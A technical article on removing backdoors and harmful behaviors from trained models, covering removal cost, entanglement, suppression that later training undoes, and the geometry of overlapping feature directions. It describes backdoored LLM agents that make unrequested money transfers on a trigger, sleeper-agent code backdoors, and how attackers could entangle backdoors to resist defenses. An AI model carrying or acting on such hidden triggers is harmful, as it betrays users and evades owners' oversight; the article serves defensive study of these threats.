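# Harmful behaviors tied to useful capabilities to resist removal

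## Removing a behavior from a trained model, and what entanglement means

A trained neural network stores all of its abilities in one shared set of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers to improve the model's outputs, but it doesn't reserve separate ones for wanted and unwanted behaviors. Anyone who later tries to remove a harmful behavior therefore has to find out whether useful abilities depend on the same parts of the network. If every available way of removing the behavior also removes useful abilities, the behavior is entangled with them. Much of the evidence on when this happens comes from computer security, where researchers deliberately plant unwanted behaviors in models and then try to remove them.

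In a typical case, a company downloads an open-weight model (one that anyone can copy and run) and uses it as an agent that pays bills and moves files. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, built such agents from Qwen3-8B, a small open language model. One of them handles banking tasks normally until it reads an internet address from a particular block, and then it makes a money transfer that the user didn't request. Backdoors of this kind fired on close to 100% of the inputs that contained the trigger pattern and on none of the others. The company receives only the finished model and doesn't know the pattern, the response, or the data that the attacker trained on. It wants to stop the transfers while keeping the agent able to do the banking.

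Some malicious downloads are easier to clean. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found five malicious ones with 2,428 downloads between them. In the main campaign, the attacker added a remote-access program to the end of the model file and later altered the chat template, the text that the software wraps around each prompt. An owner can remove both without changing the model's weights, whereas a backdoor learned in training is part of the weights and has no clear boundary separating it from the rest of the model.

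### Weights, triggers and the usual tools

A model's weights are the numbers set by training. The model combines each input with its weights layer by layer, producing intermediate results called activations. A layer with 4,096 units produces 4,096 activations, which can be treated as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A feature direction is a direction in that space that represents one property, such as whether a text is in French. During training, a loss measures how wrong the model's outputs are. The gradient of the loss lists how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, and each training step moves the weights a small distance against the gradient.

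A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. The trigger may be a patch of pixels or a combination of words that occurs in ordinary text. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) defines a backdoored model as one network that performs two tasks, the main one and the attacker's, and switches to the attacker's when the trigger is present. The two tasks share at least the output layer. How hard the backdoor is to remove depends on how much the main task relies on the parts of the network that the attacker's task uses.

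The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the attacker's behavior. Utility is the model's performance on ordinary inputs. For image classifiers, the standard measure of utility is accuracy on a clean test set that the model has not seen (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*). For an agent, it might be the share of tasks completed. The starting level matters when reading such figures, because it can be well below 100%. Before any tampering, Qwen3-8B completed only 50–69% of the benign tasks in tests by Huang and colleagues.

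Defenders have three basic tools, which they often combine.

- Fine-tuning continues the training on clean data. Clean data never rewards the backdoor, but it does not punish it either, so the behavior fades only if the weights behind it happen to move.
- Pruning sets chosen weights, neurons or attention heads (the components that move information between positions in a text) to zero. It works well if the backdoor occupies parts that ordinary inputs hardly use.
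- Unlearning is further training or editing that aims at the behavior itself while trying to keep the rest. A defender who knows the trigger can train on triggered inputs with correct answers; one who does not has to guess at it or look for its traces in the activations.

### Removal cost

All three tools can wreck a model if a defender applies them hard enough, and a wrecked model has no working backdoor. The useful quantity is therefore the price of a given degree of removal. Let $M$ be the compromised model, $U$ its utility, and $\mathcal{T}$ the set of edits open to a particular defender. The removal cost at level $e$ is

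$$C(e) = \min_{T \in \mathcal{T},\ \mathrm{ASR}(T(M)) \le e} \big[\, U(M) - U(T(M)) \,\big]$$

where $\mathrm{ASR}$ stands for the attack success rate. In words: look at every edit the defender could make, keep those that bring attack success to $e$ or lower, and take the one that loses the least utility. Entanglement is the condition in which this minimum is large. If no edit in the set reaches $e$ at all, the cost has no finite value, and the defender needs either different tools or a different model.

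An example with invented numbers illustrates the definition. Models A and B are image classifiers with the same accuracy and the same attack success rate, so a buyer who tests them before cleaning sees no difference. The last column shows what the same edits do to a clean reference model, a version known not to contain the backdoor.

| Edit (invented numbers) | Model A: accuracy / attack success | Model B: accuracy / attack success | Clean model: accuracy |
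| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92% / 99% | 92% / 99% | 92% |
| Short fine-tuning | 91.8% / 45% | 91.5% / 98% | 91.8% |
| Pruning | 91% / 3% | 80% / 60% | 91.5% |
| Long unlearning run | 86% / 0% | 62% / 4% | 88% |

Suppose the owner will accept 5% attack success. Pruning gets model A to that level and lowers its accuracy by 1 point. For model B, only the long unlearning run works, and it lowers accuracy by 30 points. The loss depends on the target. Model B would lose 12 points if its owner accepted 60% attack success, and model A would lose 6 if its owner insisted on 1%.

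Some of that loss is general damage from the repair method, unrelated to the backdoor. The long unlearning run also takes 4 points off the clean model, so 26 of B's 30 lost points reflect entanglement. Pruning itself accounts for half of A's one-point loss. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that clean accuracy fell on every dataset with every defense tested, and that fine-tuning on a small clean set risked overfitting. Researchers who trained the backdoored model should report how the same repair affects a clean model, since they usually have one for reference and an owner usually doesn't.

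Most disagreements about "unremovable" behaviors come from differences in the set $\mathcal{T}$, which depends on how much clean data and compute the defender has, whether the defender knows the trigger, and which edits the defender may make. With unlimited data and compute, $\mathcal{T}$ includes training a new model, which may lose no utility. For this reason, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) requires a useful repair method to take fewer resources than learning from scratch. The same model can therefore be entangled for a small company but not for the laboratory that trained it.

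Any published figure is also only an upper bound on $C(e)$, because nobody tries every edit. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) compares several tools on backdoored classifiers. I-BAU and NAD suppressed the backdoors but left clean accuracy at 54.6% and 64.5%. Two pruning methods kept accuracy but left attack success at 32%. The paper's own method reduced attack success to 19.9% and had the best clean accuracy of the group. A researcher who had tried only I-BAU and NAD would have greatly overestimated $C(e)$.

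The same thing happened on a larger scale with watermarks, secret behaviors that owners plant in their models to recognize stolen copies. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, tested eleven watermarking schemes whose designers had claimed robustness after trying only a few attacks. Every scheme failed against at least one attack. No single existing attack removed all the watermarks, but combinations of attacks did, while keeping test accuracy high.

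Measuring removal and utility separately also shows which one failed, while the usual summary scores can hide this. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), for example, reports a "defense efficacy rate" that combines the fall in attack success and the accuracy kept into one number between 0 and 1. This makes methods easy to rank, but a middling score can mean either that the model kept both its accuracy and the backdoor, or that it lost the backdoor along with much of its accuracy.

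*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring $C(e)$ directly in language models. The paper distinguishes a backdoor's "resistance" (it still works after the defense) from its "costliness" (the defense works, but the model gets worse). The backdoors make Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from Meta, speak badly of a chosen subject. Another language model grades the negativity from 0 to 1, and the clean model scores 0.13. Utility is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, on which the clean model gets 0.46 and guessing gets about 0.25.

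They tried two defenses. CROW fine-tunes the suspect model so that its activations change more consistently from layer to layer, and it needs no other model. CleanGen runs a clean reference model alongside the suspect one and substitutes the reference model's words wherever the suspect model is unusually confident. The results for backdoors against the company OpenAI, with nothing but poisoned examples in the training data, differ sharply:

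| How the attacker planted the backdoor | Negativity: before / CROW / CleanGen | MMLU: before / CROW / CleanGen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several trigger words that must occur together | 0.37 / 0.12 / 0.13 | 0.44 / 0.41 / 0.46 |
| Plain fine-tuning on negative answers | 0.58 / 0.10 / 0.17 | 0.42 / 0.30 / 0.46 |

CROW silenced both backdoors, but it took 3 points of MMLU in one case and 12 in the other. Those 12 points are about 70% of the model's margin over guessing. With CleanGen the loss disappears, so the same backdoor is expensive for a defender who has only the suspect model and nearly free for one who also has a clean reference model and the memory to run two models at once. (CleanGen changes the output and leaves the weights alone, so it helps only an owner who controls how the model runs.)

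It is less certain how much of the 12-point loss is due to the backdoor. Das and colleagues list the same 0.46 for the clean model in every table, which suggests that they never applied CROW to it. The model with the multi-word backdoor, which lost 3 points under CROW, is a rough substitute for that control. If CROW's general damage is no more than those 3 points, then about 9 of the 12 come from the other backdoor, or from the state its training left the model in.

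A loss of utility alone does not show that a behavior is entangled with useful capabilities, either. Against a third attack, which used answers written by GPT-4, CROW lowered the MMLU score from 0.46 to 0.36, while negativity rose from 0.49 to 0.58. Because the removal failed, the drop in MMLU is little evidence of how much utility a successful removal would sacrifice.

### Conditions that look like entanglement

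A defender may fail to remove a harmful behavior for reasons other than entanglement. The behavior may be impossible to detect, stored in several places, resistant to training that was not aimed at it, or suppressed without being removed. Each of these can happen even when removing the behavior would take away almost none of the model's useful capabilities.

In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed that an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect unless it can break standard cryptography. Goldwasser and colleagues later showed that a defender can sometimes remove such backdoors without detecting them. They compare this to washing your hands, which works even if you don't know whether there are germs on them.

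Their simplest illustration is a program that adds numbers modulo $n$ (wrapping around at $n$) and gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To compute $x + y$, the user draws a random number $u$, uses the program to compute $x + u$ and $y - u$, then uses it again to add the two results, which cancels out $u$. Each input to the program looks random, so errors planted at particular inputs rarely affect the result, and repeating the procedure and taking the majority answer makes a mistake very unlikely. The theorems cover prediction tasks whose true answers lie close to certain simple functions, such as linear functions, polynomials and shallow decision trees. Nobody has extended them to language models, but they show that a backdoor can be undetectable and still be easy to remove.

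Conversely, knowing the trigger does not ensure that a behavior can be removed without losing capability. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned training examples cannot keep the trigger condition secret from a defender with full access to the model and as many labeled examples. A training procedure that installs the condition from labeled examples has to learn it, so the defender can run the same procedure and learn it too. Getting those examples may be hard in practice, and the proof does not cover backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing the trigger condition from detecting a backdoor, setting it off once, and removing it. The owner of the invented model B could know the exact trigger and still lose 30 points by removing the behavior.

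Redundancy can be mistaken for entanglement. A model may store the same behavior in several places, any of which can produce it, as language models do with some of their ordinary abilities. Suppose a backdoor has three copies, each on neurons that nothing else needs. A defender who prunes two of them and sees attack success stay at 99% may well conclude that the behavior is inseparable from the model, even though pruning the third would have removed it with almost no loss of accuracy. The difficulty with redundancy is finding every copy, whereas with entanglement a defender can find every part involved and still be unable to remove the behavior without losing much useful capability.

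Experiments with several different backdoors in one model come close to this case, though the backdoors are not copies of one another. Huang and colleagues installed up to four at once and then fine-tuned the model on another, unrelated backdoor. This erased about 36% of the originals, compared with about 56% when there was only one. But when they used a known trigger to unlearn one of the originals directly, attack success for the other originals also fell below 5% in 52 of 60 measurements. Extra backdoors made removal less reliable when the triggers were unknown, but they did not make the whole set very hard to remove.

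**Persistence.** A behavior persists if it survives later training that was not aimed at it. The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write vulnerable code when a trigger appeared. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), that backdoor stayed active through reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless behavior. This shows that training on other things can leave a behavior intact. It does not show that the behavior cannot be removed, though readers often take it that way.

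*BEEAR* (2024), by contrast, tested a targeted method. Its researchers planted a backdoor of the *Sleeper Agents* type in Mistral-7B, another open model, then searched for shifts in the model's internal representations that bring out unsafe behavior and trained against them. In the paper's printed examples, the model then writes safe code with or without the trigger. Mistral-7B is a different and probably easier target than the original models, and printed examples are weaker evidence than a full utility comparison. Still, the same kind of backdoor can survive general training and be removed by a targeted attempt. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their agents. Some backdoors survived the unrelated fine-tuning, but when the researchers then unlearned the backdoor they had added themselves, using training that simply completed the user's task, the original backdoor's attack success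 fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. Task performance dropped by about 4 percentage points.

**Suppression** removes a behavior from a model's output but leaves the information behind it in the model, so the removal appears to succeed until a little training brings the behavior back. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) studied backdoors in adapters, small sets of extra weights that people train on top of a fixed base model and share separately. They estimated the direction along which the trigger changes each adapted module's output and removed that direction from the weights, which lowered attack success from 60.4% to 0.0%. After they trained the cleaned adapter for a single pass on five poisoned examples, attack success was 100%.

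A test like this needs a control, because five poisoned examples can plant a backdoor in a model that never had one. The clean base model was at 0% after one pass and 100% after two, so only the result after the first pass reveals leftover information.

Image classifiers show the same pattern. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, retrained cleaned models for five passes on 1,000 images, only a few of them poisoned. In models cleaned by two of the strongest methods, attack success rose again by an average of about 82 and 85 percentage points. It stayed low in models that had never been backdoored and in models whose defender had known the real trigger and fine-tuned on triggered images with correct labels, so the result again depended on what the defender knew. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models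 by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) found that 50 poisoned samples were enough to restore high attack success after pruning-based defenses in a model that handles both images and text.

Suppression is nearly the opposite of entanglement, since the defender loses little capability but also removes little of the behavior. It complicates the measurement of removal cost, because $C(e)$ depends only on the model's output and is low even when a backdoor is only suppressed. That may be good enough for an owner who runs the model as it is. An owner who plans to fine-tune it on data from strangers should measure attack success after a short retraining of this kind, and will probably find that the removal cost is higher.

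### Deliberate and accidental entanglement

The idea of deliberately tying a behavior to useful abilities came from people protecting their own models. In *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020) noticed that a stolen copy of a model could easily lose an ordinary watermark, which tends to use separate neurons. They therefore trained models to process watermarked and ordinary inputs alike, so that a thief who removed the watermark would also damage the stolen model. They called this entanglement, meaning that "the model represents both types of data similarly."

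When a model represents a harmful behavior and a useful capability similarly, removing the behavior can damage the capability, but it doesn't always. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) reports that the direction behind a backdoor in a language model overlapped with several of the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests, so removing the backdoor carelessly could weaken those refusals. The researchers designed their edit to spare the refusal directions, which makes sense only if part of the backdoor direction lies outside them.

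An attacker can borrow the watermark designers' idea and try to entangle a harmful behavior with useful ones, but may not succeed. Das and colleagues tried a simple version, attaching a biased answer to a normal one in each poisoned example in the hope that removing the bias would also harm normal answering. For most of their attacks, this made little difference to how much CROW harmed normal answering.

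The backdoor in their experiments whose removal lowered performance by 12 points came from plain fine-tuning without that trick. They tentatively suggest that the attacker had trained the model on text derived from its own answers, which strengthened useful weights along with the backdoor, so CROW affected both. If they are right, the entanglement was accidental. Backdoors don't always become entangled this way, however. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes backdoored language models in which a very sparse set of components produced the whole behavior, and removing them left general performance intact.

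A defender can expect different results from a new removal method depending on whether the entanglement is accidental or deliberate. Accidental entanglement was never tuned against any removal method, so an edit that nobody has tried yet may remove the behavior with little damage to useful capabilities. An attacker who wants entanglement can test every published defense before releasing the model, then release the version that those defenses damage most.

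## Features that share directions: the geometry of removal

In the simplest case, a harmful behavior and a useful one depend on the same part of a network because their feature directions overlap. Geometry then gives exact formulas for the damage that deleting a direction must do. These formulas cover only linear edits, and other edits can sometimes avoid the damage.

### Why features share directions

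A layer with 4,096 units has at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. If each feature had its own, an owner could delete any feature without disturbing the others. But a network can represent more features than a layer has dimensions if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Interpretability researchers had speculated about superposition for some time before *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in very small networks.

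One of these networks had to store five features in two dimensions and then reconstruct them. Its last step was a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

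A smaller example shows why rarity matters. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) consider two features that share a single number. Each feature equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the network stores the first minus the second. A positive number means the first feature is present, and a negative number means the second is. This fails only when both are present, because they cancel and the network decodes both as absent. The expected error is $2p^2$, compared with $p$ for a network that stores one feature perfectly and ignores the other. With $p = 0.05$, these errors are 0.005 and 0.05, so sharing produces a tenth of the error.

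The nonlinear step is essential because a purely linear readout of the shared number can account for at most half of the variation in either feature, however rare the features are. The same difference between linear and nonlinear operations comes up again when a defender tries to remove one of the two features.

### What it costs to delete one of two overlapping directions

Let the unit vectors $u$ and $v$ be the directions of a useful feature A and a harmful feature B. Their overlap is the cosine of the angle between them, $r = u \cdot v$. It is 0 if the directions are at right angles, 1 if they are the same, and −1 if they are opposite.

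The obvious edit is to project B out, which means subtracting from every activation vector its component along $v$. This turns A's direction into $u - rv$, whose squared length is

$$\|u - rv\|^2 = 1 - 2r^2 + r^2 = 1 - r^2.$$

So A keeps only the part of itself that it does not share with B.

A defender who wants to keep A intact can use a different linear edit $P$, chosen so that $Pv = 0$ and $Pu = u$. To see what this costs, split A's direction into a part along B and a part at right angles to B:

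$$u = rv + \sqrt{1-r^2}\, s,$$

where $s$ has length 1. Applying $P$ to both sides gives $u = \sqrt{1-r^2}\, Ps$. The edit therefore stretches $s$ to a length of $1/\sqrt{1-r^2}$. In other words, it has to rebuild all of A from the part that B does not share, and it magnifies anything else that lies along $s$ by the same factor. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, prove both results and give an edit that achieves this minimum.

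| Overlap $r$ | Squared length of A after projecting out B | Least amplification if A stays intact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 7.09 |
| −1 | 0 | impossible |

The sign of $r$ doesn't affect either quantity, so an overlap of −0.9 does as much damage as 0.9. The damage grows slowly at first, then steeply as the overlap approaches 1 or −1. At 0.6, which is already a strong overlap, A keeps 80% of its length under the crudest edit. At 0.99 it keeps 14%, and an edit that preserves A exactly multiplies the size of some noise by seven.

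Compromises don't help much when $|r|$ is close to 1. Suppose a defender accepts a little damage to A, leaves a little of B, and limits the amplification to a factor of $K$. Samanta and colleagues show that the damage to A plus $|r|$ times the remainder of B, both measured as vector lengths, is still at least $1 - K\sqrt{1-r^2}$. With $r = 0.99$ and $K = 2$, this bound is about 0.72, so removing B completely moves A's direction by at least about 72% of its length.

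At $r = -1$, the two directions satisfy $u = -v$, so any linear edit that sends $v$ to zero also sends $u$ to zero. The layer represents only the difference between the two features' strengths. An input with A at strength 0.3 and no B is represented the same way as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3, so no later computation that uses only this layer can distinguish them. The toy networks learned this arrangement at 80% sparsity.

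These figures describe vector lengths and do not convert directly into lost accuracy, because a later layer may be able to scale up a shortened A, or may not have needed all of it. A defender can still use them to judge which overlaps are worrying.

Crowding alone forces only small overlaps in a wide layer. Shi and colleagues quote a classical result that among $d$ unit directions in $m$ dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by $\sqrt{(d-m)/(m(d-1))}$ or more. This minimum is 0.45 for 16 features in 4 dimensions, but only 0.015 for 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions. At an overlap of 0.015, projecting out B leaves A with 99.98% of its squared length. B would overlap slightly with thousands of other features, but if only a few dozen are present in any one input, the total disturbance is still small.

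If the feature directions in a large model are well spread, removing one would therefore do little damage to the others. Overlaps that make removal more damaging need another cause. Training may favor them, or an attacker may seek them out, for example by placing a backdoor on a direction that separates two classes or by requesting the unlearning of an entity that overlaps with one the owner needs.

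### An opposed pair in a small network

Samanta and colleagues tested the worst case in an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The encoder compresses the strengths of 16 features into 4 hidden numbers. Each feature is absent 90% of the time and otherwise has a strength between 0.2 and 1. A readout then computes 16 outputs. For each one, it takes a weighted sum of the hidden numbers, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a ReLU. In the main models, the researchers forced A and B onto opposite directions and kept the encoder fixed while the readout learned to reconstruct the input.

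They then tried several ways to remove B. To check whether B's output still carried information, they used AUROC, the probability that a random input containing B gets a higher B output than a random input without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives averages over 30 models.

| Edit | Detection of B (AUROC) | Error on A | Average error, 15 outputs other than B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
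| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
| Project out B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 | 0.0276 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 | 0.0270 |
| Divide B's readout by 17 | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
| Train the readout to silence B | 0.504 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |

Projecting out B's direction more than doubled the error on A. Given how often A occurs and how strong it is, an output that always read zero would have an error of about 0.041, slightly lower than that of the edited models. A accounts for only about a third of the added error, and the remaining 14 features, which also have to fit into the same four dimensions, account for the rest. LEACE, a method that removes all linearly readable information about a chosen label while changing the activations as little as possible, did about equally badly. It is also a linear edit, so it can't avoid the problem.

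The researchers also trained the readout for 5,000 steps with a penalty on B's output. This silenced B just as well and left the error on A unchanged to every printed digit. Because the encoder was fixed and each output has its own weights and bias, training B's output could not affect A's.

In all 100 opposed-pair models from a larger run, B still raised its own score before the ReLU, but training had lowered the scores so far that nearly all of them were negative and the ReLU set them to zero. Restoring one number, the bias B's output had before suppression, raised AUROC from 0.505 to 0.815. With a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B. Restoring the output's weights as well brought B back completely.

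To check that the first intervention had recovered B and not just raised its output, Samanta and colleagues tried a second one that replaced each hidden negative score with its absolute value. B's output rose sharply, but it rose more for inputs containing only A than for inputs containing only B, and AUROC fell to 0.159. A researcher who had tested only on inputs containing B would have mistaken this for a recovery. The same mistake is possible with backdoors, when someone tests a "reactivated" model only on triggered inputs.

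The partial recovery requires the old bias, so someone who only downloads the cleaned model can't use it as an attack. It barely works when A and B occur together, because they cancel before they reach the readout. It also depends on the architecture. In networks with an extra trainable layer, restoring the bias raised AUROC only from 0.509 to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. In networks that used GELU, a smoother function than ReLU, suppression shrank B's typical output by about 95%, yet AUROC stayed at 0.851, so there was nothing to restore. Anyone could read B as well as before by multiplying the output by a large number.

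Deliberately dividing the readout by 17 has the same effect. Under the penalty the researchers used, the optimal B output is one seventeenth of its normal strength, so the training objective never required B's information to disappear.

This kind of suppression doesn't require overlapping directions. The researchers repeated the experiment at 15 angles between A and B, and recovery was about the same at all of them, including at a right angle, where it was 0.811. Overlap determines how much damage a linear deletion does, but not whether a less damaging edit merely hides the feature.

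### Training the encoder as well

The experiments so far kept the encoder fixed. When the researchers let it train at the same rate as the readout, the length of B's direction fell from 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the old bias no longer helped (AUROC 0.501), and a linear classifier trained on the hidden numbers could hardly detect B either (0.511, down from 0.867).

The average error on the other outputs fell to 0.0152, compared with 0.0165 in models trained for the same time without a penalty on B. Retraining therefore removed most of B's influence without harming the other outputs, even though A and B lay in exactly opposite directions, where every linear deletion of B also destroys A. By the definition of removal cost, A and B are entangled for a defender who can only apply a linear edit to the hidden layer, but not for one who can retrain the encoder on suitable data.

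The suitable data matter a great deal. Samanta and colleagues started from the suppressed models and ran three versions of the training to find out what was shrinking B.

- Training only the other 15 outputs, on normal inputs, reduced B's length to 0.0025.
- The same training with B absent from every input left it at exactly 0.2.
- Training only B's own output reduced it to 0.1756.

Most of the shrinkage therefore came from the other outputs. B was independent of the other features, so it only added noise to their outputs, and training reduced that noise by shrinking B. The researchers prove a version of this for a simplified network, where the extra error grows with the variance of B and with how strongly the other outputs respond to B's direction.

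Fine-tuning on clean data roughly matches the second version. Weakening B would improve the useful outputs, but B never appears in the data, so the gradient on its encoder weights is exactly zero. A backdoor can therefore survive such training even when it interferes with useful abilities. The analogy is loose because a real trigger passes through weights that ordinary inputs also use.

Even the retrained models had not fully deleted B. A more flexible classifier, built from decision trees, still detected it with an AUROC of 0.722, down from 0.931 before suppression. But the remaining signal was fragile, and adding a little noise to the hidden numbers reduced the AUROC to 0.502, about chance. The same noise reduced it only to 0.915 in the models before suppression.

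Such pairs also formed when the encoder was trained freely, without forcing A and B into opposition. In 1,200 of these runs, the researchers counted how often the cosine between A and B ended up below −0.9. This happened in 13 of 240 runs when the two features occurred independently and in 116 of 240 when they never occurred together. The difference makes sense because two features that never coincide can share an axis without canceling, though preventing them from coinciding also made each slightly rarer, which may account for part of the difference. In a separate group of 30 models whose encoders had learned their own arrangement, restoring the bias raised AUROC from 0.540 to 0.658, which was less effective than in the forced pairs.

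### What a cheap edit leaves behind

For an opposed pair, the defender has three options. Deleting the direction removes B from the layer, but it also removes all of A. Silencing the output doesn't reduce utility, but someone with the old bias can partly undo it. Retraining the encoder also preserves utility and weakens B itself, but it needs inputs that contain B.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to a language model. The free edit worked because B had its own output. A behavior like making an unrequested bank transfer doesn't, since the model produces it with the same words it uses for legitimate transfers. The nearest equivalents to that edit are probably output filters and fine-tuning that mainly changes the last layers. Samanta and colleagues also ran a small test on a synthetic transformer, where raising one token's bias slightly raised that token's probability. They note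 that this follows from simple algebra, so it doesn't show whether the model recovered a feature. They don't claim that unlearning in large language models works the same way.

### Interference between unrelated features in language models

To study overlap in a real language model, researchers first need to find its feature directions. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Each direction is a candidate feature, which researchers label by looking at the texts that activate it most.

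Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, searched two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small, for pairs of features with unrelated meanings but overlapping directions, using lists of 32,768 directions per layer component. They then pushed the model's activations along one feature of a pair and measured whether its next-word predictions moved toward the words associated with the other.

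The predictions changed, and they changed more when the overlap was larger. This held after the researchers controlled for the remaining similarity in meaning. The effect was much weaker in GPT-2-Small than in Pythia-70M. It is also a best case, because the researchers tried a range of strengths for each sentence and kept the one that worked best. Still, changing one feature in these models disturbs those that overlap with it, as the geometry predicts.

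In the layer of Pythia-70M for which Gong and colleagues give the distribution, 85.5% of feature pairs had an overlap below 0.1. Projecting out one feature of such a pair leaves the other with at least 99% of its squared length, by the formula above. Even at an overlap of 0.4, the start of their highest range, 84% remains. Most unrelated features in this layer could therefore be separated with little loss, and only a small minority of pairs would lose more. This supports the view that a strongly entangled behavior needs some special cause.

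A second experiment fits the geometry less well. When the researchers pushed along gradients computed from particular words, instead of along the autoencoder's directions, the effects were about ten times larger but hardly depended on the measured overlap. Pushing along the target feature's own gradient even worked less well than pushing along the gradients of supposedly unrelated features. The cosine between two autoencoder directions evidently leaves out much of what connects features inside the model.

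Gong and colleagues also tested whether overlaps found in both small models carry over to larger ones, by placing text associated with one feature before the prompt. In Llama-3.1-70B, text from strongly overlapping features put a place name in the top 30 predictions 28.2% of the time, compared with 24.5% for random text. For science words, the figures were 48.2% and 42.2%. Gemma-2-9B showed no significant effect for science words, and for numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, weakly overlapping features worked slightly better than strongly overlapping ones. Some transfer between models therefore occurs, but it is inconsistent and usually amounts to a few percentage points.

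Most of the shared overlaps are unexplained. The researchers had two language models look for an indirect link in 459,229 such pairs, and at least one model found a plausible link in only 27.7% of them. So a defender can't rely on common sense to guess which useful features a deletion will disturb.

In the paper's last experiment, the researchers altered single neurons. In general, the more features a neuron was connected to, the more the predictions changed. But for neurons connected to more than 500 features, amplifying them had very large effects, while silencing them had less effect than silencing neurons with fewer connections. In these two models, at least, the number of features connected to a neuron is a poor guide to how much pruning it would change the predictions.

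### How far the toy geometry holds in large models

Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks," and the main obstacle is still that nobody knows a real model's true features. In a toy model, the researcher chooses the features and can read their directions off the weights. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, note that superposition can't be measured exactly in real models for this reason. All the overlaps reported for language models are therefore between estimated directions.

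There are reasons to be cautious about the estimates. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. They also point out that some features span more than one direction. Several language models, for example, represent the days of the week as a circle in a two-dimensional plane, so deleting a single direction would remove only part of that feature.

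Some of the apparent sharing comes from words with several meanings rather than from superposition. If a neuron responds to both the "lender" and "riverside" senses of "bank," the model may have packed two unrelated concepts into it, or the neuron may just respond to the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, separated these explanations by comparing sentences that shared a word but not a meaning with sentences that shared a meaning but not a word. In nine models of up to 70 billion parameters, the shared word produced more overlap in neuron activity than the shared meaning did. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for the same meaning.

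Counts of neurons with several meanings therefore overstate how much unrelated material a model has packed together. This is mildly good news for someone trying to remove a behavior, because the part due to word form is concentrated. Removing 20 dimensions, at most 1% of the space, closed 37–51% of the gap between the two conditions. When Ait Hou and Hwa edited facts about one sense of a word and left these word-form neurons alone, the edits affected the other sense less, but the selectivity score rose only from 0.519 to 0.540.

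Even with the right features, a defender would still have to find out how they connect. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, explain that superposition may also create connections between features that are side effects of overlap and serve no useful function. They consider this a central obstacle to getting from explanations of a model's behavior on one example to a general account of the model. A defender needs the general account because an edit to the weights applies to every input.

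Two results suggest that overlap in real models is at least manageable. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) inserted a sparse autoencoder into the middle of Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B and fine-tuned both with a penalty on overlap between the autoencoder's directions. Overlap was highest without the penalty, so the features did not move toward right angles on their own. With the penalty, overlap fell steadily, while accuracy on grade-school math problems stayed about the same.

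Interventions on single features also became cleaner. In one example, the researchers replaced the feature for the name Mike with one for the prefix "aqua." The model solved the same word problem about a character called Aquaman and still got 624. Much of the overlap in this model was evidently unnecessary for its math ability, which suggests that a defender could reduce overlap first and then delete the unwanted feature. But nobody seems to have tried this on a backdoor, and the math problems test only a narrow part of what the model can do.

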